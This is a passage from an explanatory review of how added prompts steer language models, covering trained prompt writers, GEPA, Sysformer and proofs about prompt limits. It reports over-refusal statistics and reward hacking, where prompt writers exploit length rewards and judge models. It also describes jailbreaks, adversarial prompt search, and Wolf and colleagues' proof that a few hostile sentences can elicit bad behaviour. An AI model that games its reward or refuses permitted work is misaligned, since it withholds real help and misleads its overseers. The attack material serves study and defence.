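| Offer condolences, then write a formal letter. | 1 | +1 |
| Acknowledge the loss. Use a formal tone in the letter. | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantage is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for each failed piece of advice and (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for each successful one. The update makes the last two pieces more likely for this message and the first two less likely. Because the prompt writer uses many of the same weights for similar messages, the update also changes its advice for other bereaved users.

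If only one of the four had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt writer would have learned nothing, so a training set needs problems that the target model sometimes gets right. In their coding experiment, Asawa and colleagues removed every problem that the target model had failed in all five attempts.

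Comparing advice within a group also saves computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO doesn't need the second model that some older methods train to predict the expected reward. But GRPO needs many samples for each input. Asawa and colleagues calculate that 20 passes through 200 examples, with groups of eight, would take 32,000 calls to the target model. They estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a leading commercial model, so they trained their prompt writers with cheaper target models and then used them with stronger ones.

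The rewards are also noisy because the target model's replies vary. Suppose good advice succeeds 80% of the time and poor advice 40%. If each is judged on a single reply, the poor advice will score higher in 8% of comparisons (0.4 × 0.2) and tie in another 44%. Li and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the scores of four replies to each instruction. Asawa and colleagues considered doing the same but could not afford the extra calls.

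### Results on tax, translation and coding

Asawa and colleagues tested their method on three specialised tasks:

| Task and measure | Target model | Alone | With untrained prompt writer | With trained prompt writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | – | 85.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang (chrF) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
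| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | – | 47.8 |
| Fixing software bugs (average steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | – | 26.3 |

The first target model in each pair took part in training. The second received advice from the same prompt writer without any further training.

The tax test used the three-step design. The untrained prompt writer lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 12.8 points, probably because its comments led the model to change correct answers. Adding a second model without training or testing it can therefore make replies worse. After training, the prompt writer raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 12 points above what the model scored alone, and GPT-5.2 gained even more. However, the test had only 25 questions, all from the easiest part of the benchmark, and 12 points is equivalent to three questions. The scores seem to be averages over repeated runs, since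 64.8% of 25 is not a whole number. Repeating the test reduces the effect of random variation in the replies, but it does not make the 25 questions more representative of tax work.

Kalamang is a language with very few speakers and little written text. The score, chrF, measures how closely a translation's characters match those of a reference translation. A human expert scored 51.6. The prompt writer raised GPT-4o mini's score a great deal but GPT-5's by only 1.6 points, because GPT-5 already scored close to the expert. This suggests that a prompt writer can become much less useful when a deployer switches to a better target model.

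In the coding test, all the problems came from one software library. The reward was 0 for an unsolved problem and between 0.5 and 1 for a solved one, with more for finishing in fewer steps. With the untrained prompt writer, Gemini 2.5 Flash took fewer steps but solved only 52.6% of the problems, down from 61.2%. The trained prompt writer kept most of that reduction in steps and brought the success rate back to 61.2%. Telling Gemini to be efficient made no measurable difference. For Gemini 3 Pro, steps fell from 31.7 to 26.3, or about 17%. The abstract gives 24.6%, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

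Training also changed the kind of advice the prompt writer wrote. For one bug, the untrained prompt writer produced a long plan with a suggested fix. After training, it produced an instruction for the target model to inspect one part of the code and included the exact search command.

The method did not significantly improve results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the target model. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the target model already knew everything the prompt writer could learn. Training the prompt writer would likewise bring no significant gain on the bereavement message if the target model already handled it tactfully.

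### Learning preferences that nobody wrote down

A target model cannot know what a particular person likes unless something in its input supplies that information. Asawa and colleagues tested this with reviews of books and films for five named users. Each user had a hidden preferred length, from 10 to 1,000 words. The prompt writer received only the user's name and the request, and the reward was:

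reward = 1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

One user, Matei, wanted 10-word reviews, so a 20-word review scored 1 / (1 + 10/10) = 0.5. Before training, the prompt writer wrongly described Matei as liking detailed reviews and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words.

The trained prompt writer averaged 0.94 out of 1 on this task. In a second test, the hidden preference was a reading level, such as elementary school or college professor, and a judge model found the right level 99.6% of the time. In a third test, on how students liked to have mathematics explained, the average reward was 0.948. With GPT-5 as the target model, the prompt writers raised rewards from 40–60% of the maximum to at least 85%.

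The trained prompt writers also did better than a static prompt that listed every user's preference. With 100 users in the length test, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with a trained prompt writer. With the list, the target model had to find the right entry before following it. But a deployer who already knew the preferences could more simply use a rule that looks up the user's name and inserts only that person's preference.

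Training makes more sense when nobody knows the users' preferences, though it needs feedback from each user. The five-user experiment used 90 training requests per user, and the 100-user experiment used 10. The prompt writer could not infer a new user's preferences from the name alone. Its starting instructions also mentioned length as a hint. Without the hint, it scored only 0.75 after five passes through the data, but it reached 0.94 after 20.

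The reading-level test comes closest of these to measuring tone. None of the tests covers a case like the bereavement message, where the right reply depends on what has just happened to the user.

### One carefully improved prompt

Automatic methods can also improve a static prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that works without changing any weights:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool and runs the target model with it on a few training examples.
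2. Another language model examines the prompt, the target model's work, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program. It then writes a revised prompt.
3. GEPA tests the revision on the same examples and adds it to the pool if it scores higher.

GEPA keeps prompts that do best on particular examples and sometimes revises them instead of the prompt with the highest average score, since they may contain a useful idea that it lacks. Across four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always revising the highest-scoring prompt.

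GEPA did poorly in Asawa and colleagues' experiments, scoring 58.4% on the tax questions and 33.0 on translation, no better than the target model alone. It barely helped with personal preferences. The comparison appears careful, since GEPA could use the reward as often as the trained prompt writer could, and GEPA's developers helped to check the personalisation tests. Matei Zaharia and Alexandros Dimakis co-wrote both papers. But the personalisation tasks favour per-input prompts by design, because no single length suits both someone who wants 10 words and someone who wants 1,000.

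GEPA did much better in its developers' tests. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, it raised the average score from 45.23 to 54.85. Training Qwen's weights with GRPO raised the average to only 48.91, even though GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per task and GEPA used at most 7,051. GRPO scored higher on only one task, a set of competition mathematics problems. These results are compatible with those of Asawa and colleagues, because GRPO here trained the target model rather than a prompt writer. They suggest that one good prompt can be enough when most inputs to a task need the same advice.

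*RLPE* (2026) reported mixed results from training a 9-billion-parameter prompt writer for each of three benchmarks. On puzzles and general reasoning, the trained writer's prompts beat those from GEPA and from two much larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On planning problems, it scored 0.466, behind GEPA at 0.508 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.581. Training clearly helped, since on all three benchmarks the trained writer's gain over the baseline prompt was more than twice the untrained writer's. But a deployer cannot assume that a trained prompt writer will beat a well-chosen static prompt on a new task.

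GEPA is strong partly because it learns from written feedback, while GRPO reduces each result to a number. *AdviSD* (2026) uses both. After a task ends, a copy of the prompt writer receives feedback on what happened and proposes corrections to the earlier advice. A correction can sound sensible and still not change what the target model does, so AdviSD estimates how much the original advice affected the target model's recorded response and uses this estimate to select which corrections to learn from. With Gemini and Claude as target models, AdviSD beat GRPO-trained prompt writers by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points on BFCL-v3, a test of whether models call software functions correctly.

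### Changing numbers instead of words

*Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changes the numbers that represent the system prompt inside the target model, whereas the methods above all produce text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sysformer is a small network, attached to the target model's input, that adjusts the system prompt's embeddings to suit the user's message. A 20-token system prompt still has 20 embeddings afterwards, but they no longer need to match any words.

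Sharma and colleagues trained Sysformer on harmful and harmless requests. Training makes the target model more likely to reply "I am sorry I cannot help you" to harmful requests and to answer harmless ones helpfully. The objective can also penalise embeddings that move far from the originals, to preserve the deployer's instructions.

Training leaves the target model's weights fixed but requires access to them, because the software has to trace each embedding's effect through the whole model to calculate how to change that embedding. This gives a more precise signal than a score for a finished reply, but it takes so much memory that the researchers tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Even after training, the deployer needs a model that accepts embeddings as input, which rules out commercial services that accept only text.

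On a test of 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, Llama 2 7B with an ordinary system prompt refused 70% of the harmless ones. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Sysformer reduced over-refusal to 6.7%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 90%. Zephyr 7B, a model without safety training, initially refused only 33% of harmful requests. Sysformer raised that to 93%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.7% to 16.7%.

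Sysformer did not initially help against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Sharma and colleagues then added examples of six kinds of jailbreak to the training data. In a test of 28 kinds, including 22 that were not in the training data, each of the four models had an average refusal rate between 48% and 73%, so many attacks still succeeded.

Embeddings also make the instruction unreadable to people. When the untrained prompt writer recommended 500 words for Matei, a developer could see the mistake in the advice. With Sysformer, the developer can only examine the replies and guess what went wrong. If the system prompt said "be brief", no one could check whether the adjusted version still means that. The penalty for moving away from the original limits the numerical change but does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same, and some of the settings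 the researchers tried left the penalty out. Embeddings also work with only one model, whereas Asawa and colleagues could take a prompt writer trained with GPT-4o mini and use its advice with Claude.

People can't always predict a prompt's effect, even when the text is readable. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics while still giving the model everything it needed. The prompt they found surrounded the usual instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with a placeholder instead of the answer. A developer reviewing that prompt might think it odd but would be unlikely to expect such a large effect.

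Li and colleagues suggest that a future prompt writer and target model could communicate in a "machine language" that people would not find natural. That might improve scores, but it would give up the main advantage of text over embeddings.

### What the reward leaves out

A prompt writer learns whatever phrasing raises its reward, even if the reward doesn't capture what the deployer wants. In the review experiment, the reward measured only length, so ten words of nonsense would have received the full reward for Matei. The trained prompt writer found a less extreme shortcut. Its advice for a review of *Frankenstein* included a complete example: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." If the target model copied this 11-word sentence, it would receive a reward of about 0.91. The small model would then have written the reply, and the deployer would get little benefit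 from paying for a stronger one.

A judge model can assess more than length, but a prompt writer can learn to exploit the judge's preferences. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that trained prompt writers could raise the scores that judge models gave, even when those judges had not been used in training.

Suppose the office assistant's judge rewards replies for acknowledging the user's feelings. If most of the training messages come from people in distress, the prompt writer could earn a high average score by always asking for condolences. An employee with a question about spreadsheets would then receive unneeded sympathy. To prevent this, the deployer would need plenty of ordinary messages in the training data and a judge that marks down unnecessary sympathy. The prompt writer should also be able to add nothing, as Canary does when it labels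 a conversation casual.

Another solution is to reward the advice instead of the reply. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trains a safety model to label a request harmless or harmful and explain why. The model learns first from examples and then through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward based on whether a judge model rates its output as matching a reference answer. The paper adds the second stage partly because too much training on examples made the model flag more harmless requests as harmful.

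This reward does not depend on the final reply, so it is harder to exploit through the reply's wording, but it also does not measure whether the advice helps. A correct "harmless" label with a good explanation earns the full reward even if the target model then refuses the request.

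## Why does added text change a reply, and what can be proved about it?

Training can find instructions that score well, but researchers cannot tell from a score why an instruction works or whether it will work on the next message. Some look for an explanation by comparing a model's internal computation with and without the instruction. Others prove theorems about what added text can and cannot make a model do.

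### What changes inside the model

A language model passes the embeddings of its input through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Researchers call the numbers at each layer activations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much a system prompt changes these activations.

The researchers wrote 20 short system prompts, four in each of five categories. They ran 17 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 general queries, once with each system prompt and once with none. They compared runs using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of overall activation patterns from 0 to 1, and counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. A prompt's "penetration depth" is the percentage of layers it changes, so a prompt that changes 16 of a model's 32 layers has a depth of 50%.

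| Category | What the prompts specify | Layers changed, average of 14 models up to 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A character or profession | 50.3% |
| Format | The structure of the reply | 44.5% |
| Domain | A subject area to stay within | 26.2% |
| Safety | Content to refuse or moderate | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Almost nothing | 4.9% |

The gap between persona and safety prompts persisted in the largest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%. The safety prompts were slightly longer on average, so length does not explain the difference. The requested style seems to matter more. A prompt to act as a Shakespearean actor changed 61.2% of layers, while one for a kindergarten teacher changed 36.2%, perhaps because a chat model's normal style is already closer to the teacher's.

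The low figure for safety prompts in Usama and Chang's study may only reflect the queries, none of which was chosen to be harmful. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests should change little about the answer to a factual question, whereas a Shakespearean persona should change every sentence. The data from these 100 queries therefore do not establish their conclusion that safety prompts register in a model without deeply affecting what it does, or that this explains why jailbreaks keep defeating such prompts.

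Usama and Chang also compared restrictive safety prompts with one that told the model "You have no restrictions". Both kinds changed the layers in nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.997, and they call the two kinds computationally indistinguishable at this level. But CKA measures how much the activations change, not in which direction, so two opposite instructions could push the same layers in opposite directions and get the same scores.

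A simple classifier identified the category of prompt from the model's activations with 97.8% accuracy on average and at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. The instruction's effect can therefore be detected throughout the model, even where CKA barely falls. However, there were only 19 different prompts, so the classifier may have learned to recognise individual prompts instead of categories.

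To check whether the changed layers affect the reply, Usama and Chang replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, then did the same for the five least changed layers. Replacing the most changed layers had the larger effect on the output in 16 of the 17 models. This is partly expected, since swapping activations for nearly identical ones can hardly change the output. The test used 10 coding queries and measured how much of the output looked like code, so it provides no direct evidence about safety or tone.

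Models in which system prompts changed more layers tended to give more varied replies under different prompts. On a measure of variation where 0 means identical wording, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.683, with 68.8% of layers changed. But SmolLM2 1.7B still scored 0.493, even though prompts changed only 4.2% of its layers on average. A small internal change can evidently alter a reply a good deal, perhaps because each new token depends on the ones before it.

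In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that models' activations already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones without a safety prompt. Adding the prompt typically moved the activations for both kinds of request in a direction associated with refusal. The prompt mainly made refusal more likely and did little to help the models recognise harm, which would explain why a safety prompt can lead models to refuse harmless requests.

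This finding is compatible with the low CKA scores. Usama and Chang prove that, for small changes, the fall in CKA grows at most with the square of the change, so a slight push towards refusal might hardly lower the score. It could still cause a refusal if the model was already close to refusing.

### Text as evidence

These measurements show where an instruction has an effect, but not why text steers a model at all. One explanation is that language models learn to predict the next word in text from many kinds of writers, and predicting well requires working out what kind of text the input is. Everything already in the input is evidence about that. A letter that opens "Dear Ms Shaw" is probably formal, and formal letters seldom continue with "quick heads-up".

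Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They explain how a network trained on many tasks comes to behave like a Bayesian predictor, which initially expects the mix of tasks it was trained on and updates that expectation as evidence arrives. A prompt supplies evidence chosen to favour the task the deployer wants.

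Their account also implies that there are some targets that no prompt can reach. For example, a predictor trained only on coins that land heads either 30% or 70% of the time always forecasts a weighted average of those two rates. A long run of heads moves its forecast toward 70%, but no sequence of flips can raise it to 90%, which would require changing the predictor's parameters.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to bad behaviour. They write the model's probability for any sequence of sentences as a mixture of two components:

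P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad one before any text arrives. After some text, the odds of the bad component are:

new odds = old odds × P₋(text) / P₊(text)

Suppose the bad component starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and a user writes sentences that are each ten times likelier to come from it than from the good one:

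| Sentences so far | Odds of the bad component | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |

Five sentences turn a behaviour that almost never appears into one that almost always does. Most of the change happens between the second sentence and the fourth. A deployer who tested the model with one such sentence would see bad behaviour about once in 100 replies and might conclude that the behaviour was under control.

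An auxiliary prompt changes the odds by the same rule. If its text is 1,000 times more likely under the good component, it lowers the starting odds from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 1,000,000. The user's five sentences raise them to 1 to 10. Three more sentences raise them to 100 to 1, which the first five would have reached without the auxiliary prompt.

A per-input prompt can also be written in response to the user's text. If the odds have reached 100 to 1, the same auxiliary prompt brings them back to 1 to 10. Two more sentences from the user then raise them to 10 to 1, and each side can keep countering the other as long as it can add more text.

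The components could also be casual and formal letter writers. An instruction to keep a formal tone favours the formal writer, but twenty turns of slang from the user are evidence for the casual one. This may partly explain why an instruction weakens over a long conversation, although the account does not predict how fast.

This account may also explain why telling OPT-6.7B not to write toxic text made its output more toxic. In ordinary documents, toxic language is more likely to appear near a sentence that mentions it. A model trained to follow instructions has been trained on many examples in which such a sentence precedes a polite reply, so the same words make a polite reply more likely. Under this account, an instruction works because training has made it a sign that a compliant reply will follow.

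### What Wolf and colleagues prove

The formal result requires a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The bad component's average score must be at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before. Each sentence drawn from the bad component must also, on average, add more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds. In the example, β is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3.

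Under these conditions, Theorem 1 proves that some text exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε the attacker chooses. The number of sentences required is at most:

length = [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

With α at about 0.001 and ε at 0.1, this gives (6.9 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 2.3 = 4.6, so five sentences are enough. If further training makes the bad component 1,000 times rarer, the result rises to 7.6, or eight sentences. Making a behaviour rarer therefore protects much less against an attacker than against accidents, because the attacker needs only three more sentences while ordinary users would encounter the behaviour a thousand times less often.

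Theorem 2 covers the case where a deployer places a fixed aligning prompt before the conversation. The attack still works, but the length guaranteed to be enough grows roughly in proportion to the length of that prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimate the formula's constants for one behaviour from experiments with Llama 2. With those values and a 90% chance of success, a ten-sentence system prompt adds about 20 sentences to the guaranteed length. A shorter attack might also work, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the length needed.

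Similar proofs cover two other defences. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user needs more text than in a single message. Generating several replies and sending the best one also lengthens the attack, but only by the logarithm of the number of replies. In the example, choosing the best of 1,000 would add three sentences to the attack.

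### How realistic the assumptions are

Treating the model as a mixture of good and bad components seems reasonable, since the training text comes from good and bad sources. The theorem's stronger assumption is that the bad component keeps the same positive weight however long the text becomes. Without that assumption, a behaviour can have a positive probability and still not be open to this attack. For example, suppose a model writes an abusive sentence 1% of the time regardless of what came before. Its probability of writing n abusive sentences in a row is 0.01 to the power n, which eventually falls below any fixed positive α. This model contains no component that is always abusive, so the theorem does not apply to it, and abusive text from a user would not make it more likely to write abuse.

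Real models are not so indifferent to their input, but training might make them more indifferent. Developers train chat models to give a user's text less authority than the deployer's. If a model learned to treat hostile text from a user as very weak evidence, β would be small and an attack would have to be long. If each sentence added less evidence than the last, the formula would change. The theorem does not require β to be large in a well-trained model.

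Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate β, but no one can extract the two components from a real model, so they used substitutes. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to display bad behaviour and used it as the bad component, with the original as the good one. For agreeableness, one of two behaviours they tested, β came to about 20. At that value each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly 485 million, far more than in the example. But a model trained to behave badly may differ from the original much more than any component inside the original does.

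A second experiment tested the prediction more directly by giving sentences written by the badly behaved copy to Llama 2 13B Chat. The model's replies worsened as the text grew, and its behaviour converged on the copy's after roughly three sentences, much as the theory predicts. Adding the default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Llama 2 is an old model, and the second behaviour was expressing anti-immigration views, so the results do not show that a few sentences would extract dangerous instructions from a current model.

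The theorem also assumes that an aligning prompt is a random sample of well-behaved text. Wolf and colleagues do not analyse a trained prompt writer, which searches for wording with an unusually strong effect and can add new text at every turn. The odds still suggest that a persistent user could outweigh its prompts, but the theorem does not give the amount of text this would take.

Finally, the score applies only to the next sentence. A reply that apologises and then complies would score well at first, and one that quotes an insult to reject it could score badly. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour is harder to score than their framework assumes.

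### Which outputs a prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrow a different framework from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. Engineers first ask which states a machine could be brought to by any control signal. For a language model, the existing text is the starting state and the added tokens are the control signal. An output is reachable within k tokens if some added text of at most k tokens makes the model produce it. The definition assumes that the model always picks its most probable token, which removes chance.

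The main theorem concerns self-attention, the step in which a model moves information between tokens. At each position, the model assigns a weight to every token it can draw on and takes a weighted average of the vectors computed from those tokens. The weights add up to 1. Some of the result therefore comes from the added text and some from the existing text.

Picture the output as an arrow. The arrow that the existing text would produce alone has a part that points along the target and a part at right angles to it. The added text has to cancel the second part. Bhargava and colleagues prove that k added tokens cannot do so if:

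size of the right-angled part > k × c

where c = σ × M × eᵃ / g

Here M is the largest size allowed for an added token's vector, and σ is the most the layer can stretch it. eᵃ limits how strongly an added token can attract attention, and g is the total attention score of the existing text before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If the right-angled part has size 6 and c is 0.5, ten added tokens can cancel at most 5, so the target is unreachable. With twelve tokens, the theorem no longer rules out reaching the target, but it doesn't show that any text would do so.

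Adding more tokens raises the limit, and more existing text lowers it by increasing g. This fits the formula for attention in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), in which added text and user input split the same total. If every token received equal attention, a 20-token instruction would get half of the total beside a 20-token message but only 2% beside 980 tokens of conversation. Models do not divide attention equally, so a well-trained one can still give a short system prompt a large share.

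The theorem covers one self-attention layer, whereas a real model has dozens, with other operations between them. It is therefore more useful for explaining why steering has limits than for calculating those limits for a product.

### Finding the magic words

Bhargava and colleagues also searched for short prompts that would control three older models, Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B. They placed up to ten tokens before a passage from Wikipedia and tried to make the model choose a particular next token:

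| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 added tokens |
|---|---|
| The word that really came next | More than 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon 7B) | 46% |

Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after four or fewer added tokens. A token's initial improbability was also a poor predictor of how long a successful prompt needed to be. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a model will never produce an output just because it is very unlikely without a prompt. The auxiliary prompt or text from a user could make the model produce it.

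These percentages are lower limits, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists. They also cover only a single token of output. A reply to the bereaved employee might contain 150 tokens, and making the first one "I" does not ensure that the rest express sympathy. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work.

Even when a steering prompt exists, a prompt writer may not find it. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible prompts of ten tokens. For prompts of four tokens or more, the researchers used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that traces how each token affects the target and replaces tokens accordingly. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it doesn't favor readable text, so its prompts can be strings that no person would write.

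A deployer who steers a commercial model usually has neither advantage. The prompt writer must produce ordinary instructions and learn from finished replies. It searches only a tiny part of the space of possible prompts, whether it picks from a fixed pool, as CCLUB does, or learns through reinforcement learning. The prompt it finds is only known to work on the messages it was tested on, while the definition of reachability allows a different prompt for every message.

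### What a prefix cannot change

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) examine what added text can do to a model whose weights are fixed. They study prefixes, which are vectors placed before the input at every layer. A prefix is more powerful than ordinary text, because every text prompt has an equivalent prefix but most prefixes correspond to no text. So a prompt placed before the user's message cannot do anything that a prefix cannot do.

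Suppose that at one position a layer divides its attention among three words of the user's message in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix that attracts half of the attention leaves the words with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. All three have shrunk, but their ratio is still 6 to 3 to 1. No prefix can make the layer attend more to the third word than to the first. If the prefix consists of a single vector, the layer's new output is:

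new output = a × v + (1 − a) × old output

Here a is the share of attention that the prefix attracts, and v is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The user's message affects how far the output moves towards v but doesn't change v. A longer prefix provides several such vectors to mix. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change the attention ratios.

Petrov and colleagues demonstrate this with very small models that sort ten digits. They trained one to sort in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After full fine-tuning on descending order, it scored 85% on the new task, but with a trained prefix instead, it scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

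Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. Another small model had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. With no indication of the task, it did each one correctly about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised its accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

A larger version could also combine skills. With a prefix, it learned to sort in ascending order and then add one, a task it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on counting how often each digit appeared. A similar model learned the counting task with 92% accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned some of its weights, adjusting exactly as many numbers as the prefix contained. The prefix therefore had enough numbers, and failed because of where they went in the model.

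This supports the view that a prompt selects and combines skills a model already has. Current models can already write condolences and formal letters, so the instruction for the bereaved employee only has to select those skills. This view could also explain jailbreaks. As Petrov and colleagues point out, if text cannot teach a model a new harmful skill, a successful jailbreak suggests that safety training had hidden the skill without removing it. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, the training had left α small but still positive.

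The restriction is strict only for the layer where the prefix enters. The prefix changes that layer's output, which the next layer takes as input, and so can change the next layer's attention. Petrov and colleagues argue that this indirect influence is still weaker than fine-tuning, but they do not prove how much weaker it is in a large model. They accordingly revised their abstract, describing these methods as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in an earlier workshop version and later as only "potentially" so.

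The results may not apply to a text prompt that comes after the user's message, because the prompt's activations in deeper layers depend on that message. A deployer who appends an auxiliary prompt after the latest message, as in the bereavement example, may have more influence than this analysis suggests, but this is still an open question.

### Why prompting can also approximate any function

A few months later, the same researchers published a result that seems to contradict the first. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention layer, can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the model needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence length.

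The two results are compatible. The first is that a prefix cannot change how a layer divides its attention among the words of the input, whatever the model's weights. The second is that weights exist with which a prefix can make a model approximate any function, and a model with those weights does so without changing that division.

A construction in the 2023 paper shows how this is possible. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and answers each token with one token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sets of answers to the three tokens. An ordinary one-token prompt can select at most three of these sets, because it has only three possible values. But a vector can store a list of answers. To make the model answer 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 1, the deployer supplies the vector (2/3, 3/3, 1/3). The model uses the user's token as a position in this list and returns the answer stored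 there. With different vectors, the model can produce all 27 sets without any change in its attention.

In this case the prefix contains the entire solution, and the model only looks it up. Someone has to know every answer beforehand, so the model would be pointless as an assistant. Petrov and colleagues add that real models do not work this way, because developers train them on words, not on vectors that contain lookup tables.

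*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) extends the positive result by proving that even one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions. The prompt again supplies the knowledge, because its vectors act like stored data points. The layer averages the stored answers, giving more weight to points near the query. Greater precision requires a longer prompt, larger vectors or a wider model.

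*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one particular transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could compute anything a computer program can, given the right prompt. This result, too, is about a mathematical construction. It does not show that a commercial chatbot contains the same machinery, or that its prompt writer could find the necessary text. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a review of such theorems, still lists the approximation of discrete functions by prompting as an unexplored question, a gap that matters to a deployer who can send a model only words.

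### What a guarantee would require

None of these theorems guarantees that an auxiliary prompt will prevent a bad reply. Such a guarantee would have to take roughly this form, where B is the set of bad replies and ε is a small number:

for every user input x, the probability that y is in B, given s and x, is at most ε

The deployer would first have to define B precisely enough to tell whether any given reply belongs to it. That is easy for "contains the word 'joke'" or "exceeds 200 words", but much harder for "insensitive to a bereaved person", because people disagree about what is insensitive and the answer depends on the conversation.

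The limit would then have to hold for every input, including inputs an attacker designs. Tests alone cannot establish this. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations produce no bad replies, the deployer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for conversations of the same kind. CCLUB's regret bound does not guarantee this either, because it compares average results with those of the best available prompt.

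Even if ε is one in a million, a service that sends ten million replies a day could still send ten bad ones on an average day. Under ordinary random sampling from the full vocabulary, text alone can make a bad reply extremely unlikely, but it cannot reduce ε to zero. A language model calculates the probability of each token with an exponential function, which is never exactly zero. The probability of a reply is the product of these token probabilities, so it is always positive, whatever the auxiliary prompt contains.

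Something other than the instruction must therefore enforce the limit. Software that cuts off every reply after 200 words guarantees that no reply is longer, even if the model does not follow an instruction to be brief. An output filter can likewise guarantee that a forbidden word never appears. Both work because they act on the output, regardless of how the model responds to its input.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies this principle to less mechanical rules. It controls decoding and leaves the weights unchanged. A separate cost model scores how unsafe the text is. The method tracks the total score as it generates the reply and penalises continuations that would exceed a set limit. If the penalty is large enough and the resulting optimisation problem is solved exactly, the probability that a reply stays within the limit approaches 1.

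The working system only approximates that solution, and the guarantee covers only what the cost model measures. If the cost model assigns no cost to announcing a father's death with "Hi Sam, quick heads-up", the method can produce a message that opens that way and still satisfy the guarantee.

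## How is prompt steering measured, and how strong is it?

Researchers measure how well a particular instruction works because no theorem predicts it. They run the target model on the same messages with and without the instruction and compare the replies. Steerability is how far the model's behaviour moves in the intended direction.

Suppose 40% of an office assistant's replies are formal without an instruction and 70% are formal with one. The instruction added 30 percentage points, half of the 60 it could have added. A deployer who saw only the 70% could not tell whether the instruction had any effect. A model that starts at 95% can gain only 5 points, however well it follows instructions.

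### Personas and yes-or-no questions

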